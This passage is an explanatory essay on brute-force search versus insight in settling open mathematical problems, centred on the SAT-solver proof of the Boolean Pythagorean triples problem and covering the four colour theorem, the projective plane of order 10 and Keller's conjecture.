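# Which open problems have fallen to brute search and which have needed insight

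## What brute search and insight mean for an open problem

An open problem in mathematics is a statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Some problems stayed open for decades until a computer checked an enormous number of cases, while others were settled only when someone found a new argument. To predict which open problems more computing will settle, we need to know what the problems already settled by computing had in common.

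*Brute search* means finding or ruling out a solution mainly by generating and testing many candidates, with few ideas specific to the problem. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, reduce it to listing the possible answers in some order and testing each one. *Insight* means a new argument or concept that removes the need for most of the testing. The difference is one of degree, and most famous results use both.

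### One object, or every candidate

*The Science of Brute Force* (Heule and Kullmann, 2017) illustrates the main ideas with a small puzzle. Can each whole number from 1 to n be coloured red or blue so that no three different numbers a, b and c with a + b = c all have the same colour?

For n = 8, one such colouring makes 1, 2, 4 and 8 red and the rest blue. That colouring is a *witness*, a single object that settles a question by existing and that anyone can check directly. Only twelve sums of two different numbers have a total of 8 or less, so the check takes a minute by hand.

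For n = 9 the answer is no, and proving it means showing that all 2⁹ = 512 ways to colour the nine numbers fail. An *exhaustive proof* shows that something is impossible, or always true, by covering every case. A reader can check the witness by looking at twelve sums, but checking the exhaustive proof means making sure that the search skipped nothing, which requires a record of the whole search unless there is a cleverer argument. The gap is far larger in the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks the same question about a² + b² = c². According to *The Science of Brute Force*, a computer can find a good colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 in one minute of processor time, while ruling out every colouring of the numbers up to 7,825 took more than 40,000 processor-hours.

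A *verifier* is a procedure that automatically decides whether a proposed solution is right, or gives it a score. For the puzzle, a few lines of code can check the twelve sums, and a version that counted the clashes would produce a score. Exhaustive proofs can have verifiers too. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, can record its deductions, and a much simpler program can then check them. Languages such as Lean extend this to mathematics in general by letting an author write a proof in a form that a computer can check step by step.

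A counterexample that is easy to check can still be hard to find. In July 2026, work by the AI system Claude Fable led to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about when polynomial maps have inverses. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it by machine in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. But a blind search would have had poor odds. According to *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, about 1,299 equations must all hold, while a typical polynomial of the counterexample's degree has 120 free coefficients.

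### How a search gets smaller

The *search space* is the set of all candidates. The puzzle with nine numbers has 512 candidates, and the one with 7,825 numbers has 2⁷⁸²⁵, a number with 2,356 digits. That is too many to test one at a time, so every serious search begins by making the space smaller.

*Pruning* means discarding many candidates at once because they share a flaw that rules them all out. Suppose 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3, and 4 must be red, because 1 + 3 = 4. That forces 6 to be blue (2 + 4 = 6), which forces 7 and 9 to be red (1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9). But then 2, 7 and 9 are all red, which is not allowed because 2 + 7 = 9. These six sums rule out all 128 colourings in which 1 and 3 are blue.

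Symmetry also halves the search. Swapping red and blue turns any good colouring into another good one, so it is enough to look at colourings in which 1 is blue. The pruning above then leaves only the case where 3 is red, with 5 either blue or red, and each of those leads to a clash after five more sums. The whole argument takes sixteen sums instead of 512 tests. In harder problems, many cases may remain even after using symmetry. The proof that a Sudoku needs at least 17 starting digits still required checking 5,472,730,538 cases.

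All this concerns a finite list, but most open problems concern infinitely many objects. A *finite reduction* is an argument showing that a statement about infinitely many objects follows from a finite check. The puzzle's finite reduction is very short. Any red and blue colouring of the whole numbers also colours the numbers 1 to 9, and every colouring of those contains a clash, so every colouring of the whole numbers does too.

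Where no such reduction is available, search can settle a question in only one direction. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A computer might refute it by finding one exception, but no number of successful tests would prove it. Dean and Naibo rely heavily on this asymmetry. They observe that the computer successes they studied were all statements that a single finite object could establish, and in 2024 they suggested that machine solutions of the famous open problems might be a long way off. That forecast has held up badly. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page proof of one version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which was among Dean and Naibo's examples.

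The asymmetry still holds, but Dean and Naibo acknowledge a way round it. A proof is also a finite object, so a machine can search through proofs instead of numbers. If it found a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that proof would be a witness that a verifier could check.

That space can be too large to search exhaustively. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) roughly estimates that if a prover has b possible moves at each step and the proof is D steps deep, the time to find it grows like bᴰ. With ten moves per step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and 10²⁰ of twenty. Provers therefore consider only the moves that look promising, which may rule out the shortest proof and leave a longer one. Going from ten moves to five still speeds up the search if the proof grows from 20 steps to 25, since 5²⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁷. If it grows to 30 steps, the search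 is slower than before.

### Placing a result on the scale

The classic case of an idea that replaces a search is the mutilated chessboard, a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. The remaining squares cannot be covered with dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. Every domino covers one white square and one black square, but the missing corners had the same colour, so the board has unequal numbers of white and black squares left. The argument is simple and works for a board of any even size.

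A solver that reasons by resolution, the basic rule for combining logical clauses, does badly on the same puzzle. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) cites a theorem that the length of any resolution proof of it must grow exponentially with the size of the board. On a 20 by 20 board, the solver Kissat produces a proof of more than 65 million clauses, according to *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026). Compact machine proofs exist, but they depend on two ideas that people supplied, which are to work through the board column by column and to keep count modulo 3.

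Most results that newspapers call brute force also contain an idea of this sort. The Robbins problem, which dates from the 1930s, asks whether three particular equations are enough to define a Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". According to Dean and Naibo, Winker first proved by conventional means that it would be enough to derive from the equations that some x and y satisfy "x or y = x". A program could then search for that derivation. In the 1990s, after several weeks of failed runs with other settings, William McCune's program EQP found it in eight days, with 2,612,977 attempts at rewriting terms. If the conjecture had been false, the program could have run forever without settling it.

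Three questions help to place a result like this:

1. How much did ideas shrink the space?
2. How much computing did people spend on what was left?
3. Does the finished proof compress into something a person can explain?

One idea almost completely settles the chessboard problem, with no computing, and a person can follow the proof. Winker's lemma greatly simplified the Robbins problem, but solving it still took heavy computing for its day. Anyone with patience can check the final 13-line derivation, though it is less clear whether it explains anything. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013) distinguishes proofs that grow out of a few key ideas, with some kind of story behind them, from proofs that look like a string of arbitrary steps, and a short proof can still be of the second kind.

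Ideas, guidance and computing are all hard to measure perfectly. Software can contain ideas that are easy to miss, as when someone tunes a general-purpose solver by hand for one problem. Learned guidance is even harder to classify. Dean and Naibo count FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly proposed short programs, as brute force because it needed about 2.5 million rounds. But the space of possible answers had more than 10¹⁹⁷⁵ members, so something was guiding the search, and they acknowledge that nobody has fully explained what. A complete total for computing includes failed runs, which people often leave out.

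Compression is the hardest of the three to judge. *Explanation* (2023) proposes that a proof explains a statement when a small and fast algorithm, given some input, generates it. The algorithm must be fast as well as small because a program that tries every candidate is usually very short, so by length alone brute search would count as an excellent explanation. *Compression is all you need* (2026) points out, in its own setting, that the most general measure of compression, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, is uncomputable. So a "no" to the third question is always provisional, since somebody may find a short proof later.

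Heule and Kullmann sort theorems along similar lines. They call a truth "human" if it has a proof on paper, and "weakly human" if it rests on cases that people drew up and understand but only a machine has checked. They class the four colour theorem (four colours are enough for any flat map) as weakly human. They call a truth "alien" if any list of cases that people could understand would be far too long to enumerate, but a solver finds a manageable list of its own.

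The first two questions concern the insight that goes into finding a solution, and the third concerns the insight people gain from it. The Jacobian counterexample looked like a miracle at first, and mathematicians worked out a geometric explanation afterwards. People disagree about how much the insight gained matters. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, in a 1985 interview that *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes, was unmoved by the computer proof of the four colour theorem: "A mathematical proof should not only be correct, but insightful." Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal took a similar view in an open letter of September 2026, calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Heule and Kullmann argue that some true statements may have no short proof, and that a huge proof is still knowledge if a trusted program has checked it. For forecasting, their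 argument carries more weight, because a solution can remove a bottleneck even if nobody understands why it works.

### What counts as evidence

A detailed account of one case can show which ideas came first, what the computer did and what was left over, but not how often that approach works. Comparing two results on the same subject does better at separating the effect of the method from that of the topic. For example, the colouring argument and Kissat both address the same chessboard puzzle. Running one system over a list of problems gives a success rate, but the rate is only as informative as the list. Experts can read a finished proof and judge whether it contains a new idea or a clever arrangement of old ones, which verifiers don't do, though experts may disagree.

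Complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem needs as it grows, can prove things that no experiment could. The theorem about the chessboard covers every possible resolution proof. It does not apply to other proof methods, though, and such results often leave open what happens at one particular size. Problems in the natural sciences test whether the lessons of mathematics apply outside it. There, answers are often checked by laboratory experiments, which may be slow, expensive or wrong.

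Single cases need the most caution, since they were published because they succeeded. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that most public evidence about AI and mathematics has this selection bias, and that announcements often omit the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help and how much of the answer was already in the literature. Epoch AI, a research group, calls the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator." Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether a system that solved five problems tried ten or five hundred.

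The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* covered an AI solution to one of the many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also mentioned a new database of AI attempts on those questions, which put the success rate at one to two percent. Someone who read only the headlines would have guessed a much higher rate. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in that database, so the figure doesn't show how often current models succeed.

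Human insight also has a selection problem. People find long proofs even though bᴰ suggests they should not. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* says this is surely partly because they find the ones that are easy to find, though real cleverness also plays a part.

The best protection is to fix the list of problems before anyone starts. First Proof, a project that Tao describes, collects research problems whose solutions the contributors know but have never put online. Its second batch tested four AI systems on ten problems. Expert referees passed at least one solution for seven of the problems, and the three without a passing solution are also on record.

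## The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem and how a SAT solver settled it

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is unusually well documented for a problem solved by search. The three computer scientists who solved it published their programs, the processor time for each stage, and an estimate of how long the job would have taken with their first settings. From these we can work out roughly how much of the solution came from ideas and how much from computing.

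### The question and the prize

A *Pythagorean triple* is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

Simple coloring rules fail quickly. If the odd numbers are red and the even numbers blue, no triple is all red, because the squares of two odd numbers add up to an even number. But 6, 8 and 10 are all blue. Making the multiples of 5 blue and everything else red works slightly better. Every triple contains a multiple of 5, so no triple is all red, but 15, 20 and 25 are all blue.

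The mathematician Ronald Graham asked the question in the 1980s and offered $100 for an answer. Colouring the first thousand numbers is easy by hand, and by 2015 Joshua Cooper and Ralph Overstreet had reached 7,664 with a computer. It was reasonable to think the colouring might go on forever. *The Science of Brute Force* mentions a conjecture to that effect, made after limits had been found for similar equations with between 4 and 31 numbers.

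Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured with two colours so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. Graham gave Heule the cheque that May.

As Dean and Naibo point out, if the answer is no, there is a smallest number at which colouring becomes impossible, so a computer can settle the question by finding that number. But nobody knew beforehand that it existed. Each longer colouring was consistent both with colourings going on forever and with a limit slightly further on. The problem belongs to Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in anything large enough. Heule and colleagues note that in earlier work on Ramsey theory with SAT solvers, a theorem had already guaranteed a limit and the computer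 only supplied its value.

### A contradiction in five numbers

Heule opened his slides on the result with a much smaller puzzle. The goal is to colour the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that no sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour. Unlike in the earlier nine-number puzzle, a and b may be equal, so 1 + 1 = 2 counts.

Swapping the two colours makes no difference, so let 1 be red. Everything else follows:

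1. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the number 2 must be blue.
2. Since 2 + 2 = 4, the number 4 must be red.
3. Since 1 + 3 = 4, and 1 and 4 are both red, 3 must be blue.
4. Since 1 + 4 = 5, the number 5 must be blue. But 2 + 3 = 5, so 5 must also be red.

No colour is left for 5, so the puzzle has no solution. Five numbers can be coloured in 32 ways, but this argument needed only one guess.

To give the puzzle to a SAT solver, we use one true/false variable per number, where "true" means red. Each sum becomes two *clauses*. A clause is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold. For 1 + 4 = 5 the clauses are "1 is red, or 4 is red, or 5 is red" and "1 is blue, or 4 is blue, or 5 is blue". The puzzle's six sums give twelve clauses, and the solver looks for a colouring that satisfies them all.

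### Propagation, learning and looking ahead

The four steps above are an example of *unit propagation*. When all but one of the options in a clause are false, the last one has to be true. For instance, if 1 and 4 are both red, the clause "1 is blue, or 4 is blue, or 5 is blue" makes 5 blue. A solver repeats this until it reaches a clash or runs out of forced moves, and it guesses only in the second case.

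In *clause learning*, the solver traces each clash back to the guesses that led to it and adds a new clause recording that they can't all be right. In the five-number puzzle the only guess was that 1 is red, so the solver adds the clause "1 is blue". Propagation from that clause leads to the mirror image of the same clash. This second clash depends on no guess, so the puzzle is impossible. In the nine-number puzzle, making 1 and 3 both blue led to a clash. A solver would add the clause "1 is red, or 3 is red" and from then on skip all 128 colourings that break it.

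Solvers of this kind can handle formulas with millions of clauses. They keep the computation at each step small, mostly by choosing variables involved in recent clashes, and they delete most of what they learn to stay fast. Heule, Kullmann and Marek explain in *Solving very hard problems* that these solvers are very good at finding a short proof of impossibility, but have no overview of the formula and do badly when no short proof exists.

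*Look-ahead* is an older method with the opposite strengths. Before the solver chooses a variable, it tries both values, runs unit propagation each time and measures how much simpler the formula becomes. It then splits the problem on the variable that simplifies the formula most across both values. A good choice matters even in tiny problems. In the nine-number puzzle, a simple rule that counts how often each number occurs in the shortest clauses picks 1, then 3, then 5, and the search ends after six cases instead of 512. However, look-ahead is slow on very large formulas, and it can't use discoveries from one branch in the others.

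*Cube-and-conquer* combines look-ahead and clause-learning solvers. The look-ahead solver splits the problem into a very large number of pieces called cubes, each of which fixes the colours of a few numbers. The clause-learning solver then solves the cubes one at a time. Heule and colleagues had developed the method for another colouring problem in Ramsey theory.

Many processors can work on separate cubes at the same time. Heule and colleagues found that the combination is also often at least ten times faster in total processor time than the better of the two methods alone. They guess that hard problems tend to have a tree-like structure overall, which look-ahead can find, and a tangled local structure, where reusing learned clauses helps. They say this guess needs a proper theory.

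### From 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings to a million cubes

The raw search space contains 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, which is more than 10²³⁵⁵. By comparison, the universe contains at most 10¹⁰⁰ particles, according to the project's web page, *Introduction for the general public*. Heule and colleagues divided the work into five stages: encode, transform, split, solve and validate.

A 19-line program encoded the problem by listing every Pythagorean triple up to 7,825 and writing two clauses for each. There are 9,472 triples, so the formula has 18,944 clauses. Only 6,494 of the numbers appear in any triple, and the other 1,331 can have any colour. The formula for 7,824 lacks only the seven triples in which 7,825 is the largest number, but it can be satisfied and the formula for 7,825 cannot.

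The transform stage simplified the formula in two ways. First, the program removed any triple containing a number that appears in no other triple. We can ignore such a triple while colouring everything else, because if it ends up all one colour, we can change that number's colour without affecting any other triple. For example, the program removed 3, 4, 5 because 3 appears in no other triple. Removing one triple can leave another number with only a single triple, so the program repeated the step until nothing more changed. This removed 2,136 triples and left 3,745 numbers in the remaining ones. Second, the two colours are interchangeable, so the team fixed 2520, the number that appears in the most triples, as red, which halved the search.

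Even after that, more than 10¹¹²⁷ colourings were left. In the split stage, a look-ahead solver first cut the problem into exactly one million cubes, which took about 1,000 seconds on one processor core. It stopped splitting each branch once propagation had produced roughly 3,000 clauses with only two options left, a sign that the rest would be easier. Some cubes therefore fix 12 colours and others as many as 49. Making twenty yes-or-no choices in every branch would also have given about a million pieces, but they would have varied hugely in difficulty.

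The cubes were still too hard, so the team split each one again into tens of thousands of smaller pieces. The splitting took 21,900 processor-hours and produced about 40 billion pieces. Lamb, in the *Nature* news report *Maths proof smashes size record*, gives the number of possibilities checked as just under a trillion, which probably counts something other than these pieces.

The solve stage took 13,200 processor-hours, less than the splitting. A clause-learning solver worked through the small pieces of each cube in order and kept the clauses it learned from one piece to the next. The two stages together took about 35,000 hours, or two days on 800 cores of a supercomputer in Texas. Heule and Kullmann's later figure of more than 40,000 hours may include work that this total leaves out.

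The team ran the same million cubes for 7,824 and found that only one of them contained any good colourings. There are a huge number of good colourings inside that cube, but they have a lot in common. Once 2520 is red, 2,304 numbers have the same colour in all of them. In particular, 5180 and 5865 are always red, while 625 and 7800 are always blue. It happens that

5180² + 5865² = 7825² and 625² + 7800² = 7825².

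So 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. This short argument is the closest thing to an explanation that anyone has extracted from the computation. But it depends on those four numbers having these colours in every good colouring up to 7,824, and the only known way to prove that is another exhaustive search.

### Checking 200 terabytes

A good colouring of 1 to 7,824 takes about a second to check. The claim that none exists for 1 to 7,825 is harder to verify, because SAT solvers are complicated programs with documented bugs. If a bug had made the solver skip some cases, it would still have reported "impossible".

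In the validate stage, a separate, simpler program therefore checks, in order, a file of every clause that the solver learned. For each clause, it assumes that all of the clause's options are false and runs unit propagation. If that leads to a clash, the clause follows from the earlier ones. The last clause has no options, so nothing can satisfy it. If it also follows from the earlier ones, the original formula is impossible to satisfy.

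Some useful steps don't follow from the earlier clauses. For example, the formula doesn't imply that 2520 is red, but it is harmless to assume so. The proof format, DRAT, therefore also accepts a clause that rules out some solutions, provided that it can't rule out all of them. This allows a proof of just four lines for the nine-number puzzle: "1 or 4 is red", "1 is red", "4 is red", and the empty clause.

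The proof for 7,825 has three parts. A 2-megabyte file justifies the transform stage, and a 365-megabyte file shows that the million cubes together cover every colouring. The third part, the proofs that each cube is impossible, takes up almost all of the 200 terabytes. Standard compression only reduced the total to 14 terabytes, so the team published 68 gigabytes of instructions for splitting the problem. Anyone can use these to regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in another 16,000.

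Nobody had yet proved the checking program itself correct. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) addressed this in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* using Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They first added to each step a list of the earlier clauses it needs, in the right order, so that the checker no longer has to look for them. Then they wrote a checker in Coq and proved that it accepts a formula as impossible to satisfy only if it is, even when the added lists contain mistakes. Coq can turn such a proof into a working program.

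The team rebuilt the proof, which took up 175 terabytes, and the extra detail expanded it to 389. Running the verified checker on all of it took 2,608 processor-days, or about seven years on one processor. That was nearly twice the processor time needed to find the original proof.

In *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* (2019), the same three researchers later closed most of the remaining gaps. They stated the original problem in Coq and proved that the formula represents it correctly, that the simplifications are sound, and that ruling out every cube rules out every colouring. The argument also needs 1,000,001 separate checks, one for each of the million cubes and one to show that the cubes cover every case, which the researchers had to run in parallel outside Coq. A sceptic must still trust that they ran them all, but that is far less to trust than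 a SAT solver, and the result is now about as secure as other mathematical theorems.

### Where people's ideas came in

The encoding was the smallest of the human contributions. Cooper and Overstreet had already used it, and it does little more than restate the question as clauses. The simplification is a neat argument, but it left a search space whose size is a number with more than a thousand digits. People worked hardest on the rule for choosing where to split the search.

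Every clause in the formula has three options, or two once a number in it has the wrong colour. Trying a colour therefore creates new two-option clauses, and if one option in such a clause becomes false, the other must be true. The rule gives each option a value h, which estimates how strongly the rest of the formula pushes that option towards being true. A new clause "y or z" gets the weight h(not y) × h(not z), which is large when both options look likely to be false. A colour's score H is the total weight of the new clauses it creates, and the solver splits on the number with the largest H(red) × H(blue). Multiplying the scores favours numbers that simplify the problem whichever colour they get.

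Researchers had developed this kind of rule for random formulas. Heule and colleagues noticed that their formula somewhat resembled a random one, with three options in every clause and options appearing with a similar spread of frequencies. They kept the rule's structure and tuned its three constants by hand. The best values for random formulas were 0.1, 25 and 3.3, and they settled on 8, 550 and 25 for the triples.

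The team estimated from early experiments that the job would take about 300,000 processor-hours with the solver's default settings. The tuned rule reduced this to 35,000. They also compared several rules on five randomly chosen cubes, and the totals below give the time in seconds to split and solve each cube.

| Cube | Tuned rule | Default rule | Count new two-option clauses | Count variables set | Clause learning alone |
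|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104302 | 228 | 783 | 414 | 1,053 | 1,373 |
| 268551 | 108 | 141 | 155 | 708 | 150 |
| 934589 | 211 | 328 | 264 | 765 | 632 |
| 950025 | 218 | 252 | 341 | 777 | 331 |
| 980757 | 143 | 224 | 242 | 846 | 156 |
| All five | 908 | 1,729 | 1,416 | 4,149 | 2,641 |

On these five cubes the tuned rule is only about twice as fast as the default, compared with more than eight times in the estimate for the whole job. Five cubes is a small sample, and one of them accounts for most of the difference. The team also deliberately favored the other rules by switching off a feature that helps the tuned rule and hurts the rest. Because the cubes had already been through the first split, the comparison misses any benefit from a better first split. I think the larger figure is a better guide to the whole project, though it is only an estimate. Heule and Kullmann later estimated that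 the tuned rule cut the number of cases at least a hundredfold compared with the alternatives. The saving in time is smaller because the rule spends longer on each case.

Either way, the problem could have been solved without the tuning, since 300,000 hours of computation takes about 16 days on 800 cores. General methods for solving formulas of any kind, developed over decades, contributed more, and Heule and colleagues did not need to know anything deep about Pythagorean triples. Lamb credits "several techniques from number theory" with reducing the search, but the steps in the paper are the removal of lonely triples, the colour swap and the solver's deductions.

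Heule and Kullmann say there is currently no way to know in advance whether a SAT solver will manage a given problem. When people list the cases themselves, as they did for the four colour theorem, they can at least count them before starting. The triples team could estimate the computing time only once they had a way of splitting the problem and could time some of the pieces. It helped that the problem looks random and has no symmetries apart from the colour swap. In 2017 Heule and Kullmann thought SAT solvers did best on problems of that kind.

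### Whether such a proof means anything

The usual complaint is that the proof explains nothing, and Rota made a similar complaint about the proof of the four colour theorem. Kullmann himself told Lamb that the solution gives no underlying reason why the colouring is impossible and doesn't explore whether the number 7,825 means anything. The paper also describes such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

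Lamb contrasts the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem with the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns how evenly balanced a sequence of +1s and −1s can stay. In 2014 a SAT solver settled one case with a 13-gigabyte proof. The following year Terence Tao proved the general statement by conventional means, and Lamb calls his proof "a much more satisfying resolution".

In *The Science of Brute Force*, Heule and Kullmann reply that a more satisfying proof may not exist. They class some truths as "alien", and would call the triples result "strongly alien" if search turned out to be the only possible way to prove that a limit exists at all. The discrepancy problem is a milder case, because Tao's argument shows that a limit must exist, but the exact value for the case the solver settled, 1,161, still comes from the search. They expect that even if someone found an elegant proof that the triples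 colourings must stop somewhere, finding the number 7,825 would probably still need a computer.

This is plausible for the exact number, since there is no obvious reason a neat argument should produce 7,825, but it is much less clear for the existence of a limit. Nobody has shown that a short proof is impossible. The lack of one by 2017 is weak evidence that none exists, because mathematicians had not found one for the discrepancy problem either until Tao did.

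Their other reply is that engineers use the same solvers to check chip designs and railway systems. Finding a bug is like finding a good colouring, and proving that a system has no bugs is like proving that no good colouring of the numbers up to 7,825 exists. In such cases, they write, "knowledge is more important than understanding", as long as we can trust the answer. This seems right to me for railways, because passengers benefit from a proof that two trains can't be on the same track, even if nobody can read it. The argument is weaker for Graham's question, since nobody needed the number 7,825 for a practical purpose.

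Heule and Kullmann also suggest studying the huge proofs themselves. A checker can report which of the original clauses a proof used. In hardware checking, these often cover only a small part of the design, so the engineer knows where to look. Heule and Kullmann concede that proofs in Ramsey theory tend to use a large share of the clauses, so this reveals little there.

The two-colour proof does not explain why a limit exists, so it does not help with three colours. Heule and Kullmann found a good three-colouring of the numbers from 1 to 10 million, so any limit is above that, and they think it is probably far above. They say the answer might never be known. They conjecture that a limit exists for every number of colours, but each case may have only its own gigantic proof, with no single argument covering them all. For sums a + b = c, by contrast, Issai Schur proved in 1917, with a single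 argument, that a limit exists for every number of colours.

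## Other theorems proved by checking every case

Several well-known problems, including the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, have been settled by having a computer check every case. The first major success came in 1976, and a much stronger version of that result appeared in 2026. Each problem first had to be reduced to a list of cases short enough for a computer to check, which took far more ingenuity for some problems than for others.

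### The four colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties of England and wondered whether four colours are enough to colour every map so that neighbouring regions differ. There are infinitely many maps, so nobody can check them one by one. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) explains how mathematicians reduced the problem to a finite list of cases. A group of neighbouring countries is *reducible* if we can extend any four-colouring of the rest of the map to the group, perhaps after swapping some colours. If some maps need five colours, the smallest of them can't contain a reducible group, because four colours are enough for the smaller map without it. So it is enough to find an *unavoidable set*, a list of groups such that every map contains at least one of them, and show that every group on the list is reducible.

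In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he had proved the four colour theorem by checking just four cases. Once a map is simplified so that exactly three countries meet at every corner, it must contain a country with two, three, four or five sides. Kempe argued that each of these is reducible, meaning that it cannot appear in a smallest map needing more than four colours. He was right about countries with two, three or four sides, but in 1890 P. J. Heawood found that his argument for five-sided countries was wrong.

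Later mathematicians replaced the five-sided country with larger groups. In 1913 G. D. Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four five-sided countries is reducible. The ring of six countries around the diamond has 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen extend directly to the diamond, and the other 15 extend after some colour swaps. The number of colourings to check grows quickly with the size of the ring, reaching 199,291 for a ring of 14 countries.

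By the late 1940s Heinrich Heesch believed that a suitable list existed and might have about 10,000 entries. He also invented a method for proving that a list is unavoidable. Each country gets a charge of 6 minus its number of sides, and by a formula of Euler's the charges add up to 12. Moving charge between countries by fixed rules doesn't change the total, so some country must still end up with a positive charge. The list is unavoidable if the surroundings of every such country contain a group on it. In the 1960s Heesch and Karl Dürre estimated that checking all the groups might take 50,000 hours of computer time.

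No theorem guaranteed that the list would be complete. Wolfgang Haken knew this risk because he had once reduced the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, to 200 cases and settled all but two. In 1976 he and Kenneth Appel completed a list for the four colour theorem.

Few people could check Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1994) report in *The Four-Colour Theorem* that they tried to read it and soon gave up. Part of it needed a computer, and the part meant for checking by hand was "extraordinarily complicated and tedious". They found it easier to spend a year making their own proof, which has 633 groups of countries and 32 rules for moving charge, compared with Appel and Haken's more than 300 rules. In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier describes then proving the whole theorem in Coq, finishing in 2005. The largest groups have rings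 of 14 countries and involve about 20 million cases each. Gonthier proved once that his checking program was correct, and Coq could then run it on each group.

The method is still producing new theorems. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, proved that the number of places where a map can be simplified grows in proportion to the map's size. Each place is either a reducible group of countries or a short ring of countries. A program can simplify the map in all of these places at once, so it can colour a map of n countries in about n log n steps, compared with about n² for the best earlier method.

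Inoue and colleagues needed a list of more than 8,200 groups, compared with Appel and Haken's 1,482. They built it by repeatedly running a program that found neighbourhoods containing no group on the list, and adding groups until it found none. The final check covers more than 2¹⁰⁰ neighbourhoods, which the program handles in batches, and takes a couple of hours on 256 processor cores. They published their code but not a formal proof, because the computation needs a fast language such as C++ and no proof system yet has an accepted formal account of C++.

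### The projective plane of order 10

A *projective plane* is a set of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. In a finite plane of order n, every line has n + 1 points, and the plane has n² + n + 1 points and the same number of lines. Mathematicians can construct a plane of any order that is a power of a prime. A theorem rules out order 6, which left 10 as the smallest order in doubt.

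Whether a projective plane of order 10 exists is a finite question. Such a plane can be written as a table with 111 rows for the lines and 111 columns for the points, with a 1 wherever a line passes through a point and a 0 elsewhere. But there are 2¹²³²¹ ways to fill the table, so the search needed a much better starting point than an empty one.

The proof that no projective plane of order 10 exists combined the theory of error-correcting codes with computer search. Such a plane can be written as a table of 0s and 1s, with a row for each line, a column for each point, and a 1 wherever the point is on the line. Adding rows together, counting 1 + 1 as 0, gives new strings of 0s and 1s. In the 1970s MacWilliams, Sloane, Thompson and Carter proved that if the plane exists, these strings must include one with exactly 15 ones, one with exactly 16, or one with 19 in a special "primitive" arrangement.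 Each case fixes the layout of a large part of the table. Computer searches ruled out 15 in 1973 and 16 in 1986, and in 1989 Lam, Thiel and Swiercz ruled out the hardest case, 19.

*A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes the 1989 search and repeats it with SAT solvers. If we ignore the order of rows and columns, there are 66 ways to fill a corner of 6 rows and 19 columns, and mathematical arguments eliminate 21 of them. The other 45 extend to the next 37 rows in about 640,000 ways, none of which leads to a complete table. The 1989 search took about 27 months on one computer and three months on a much faster one. The SAT version took about 24 months of processor time, spread over many machines.

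The original search left no certificate, so readers had to trust the program or write a new one. Bright and colleagues got different counts from the 1989 team in eight of the 45 cases. In seven of them the older count was higher, which could just mean that the older program did some work twice. In the remaining case the 1989 team counted 5,958 partial tables and Bright and colleagues counted 8,040. If the new count is right, the older search may have missed 2,082 possibilities. An independent check in 2011 had produced a total that matches neither. The cause of the mismatches is unclear, and the older code and data no longer exist.

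The SAT search also found that there is no such plane. It produced about 110 tebibytes of proofs, which a separate program checked in about 33,000 core-hours. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020) gives about a terabyte of checkable proofs for the case of 16 ones. But Bright and colleagues say their result is not a fully formal proof, because nobody had put Carter's theorem into a form that a computer could check.

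### Turning Keller's conjecture into a graph

In 1930 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that in any tiling of space by unit cubes aligned with the axes, at least two cubes share a complete face. In the plane, the cubes are squares. Even if we slide a whole column of squares up or down, each square still shares a full edge with the next one in its column.

By 2002 mathematicians had proved the conjecture for up to six dimensions and refuted it for eight or more. Only dimension seven was left. Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues (2019), in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture*, settled it, and they explain how earlier mathematicians had turned a question about infinitely many cubes in continuous space into one about a finite graph. The reduction has four steps:

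1. Suppose that some filling of seven-dimensional space has no shared faces. Take the 2⁷ = 128 cubes that contain the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and repeat this block every two units in each direction. Hajós showed that the result also fills space without shared faces. So a counterexample needs only 128 different cubes.
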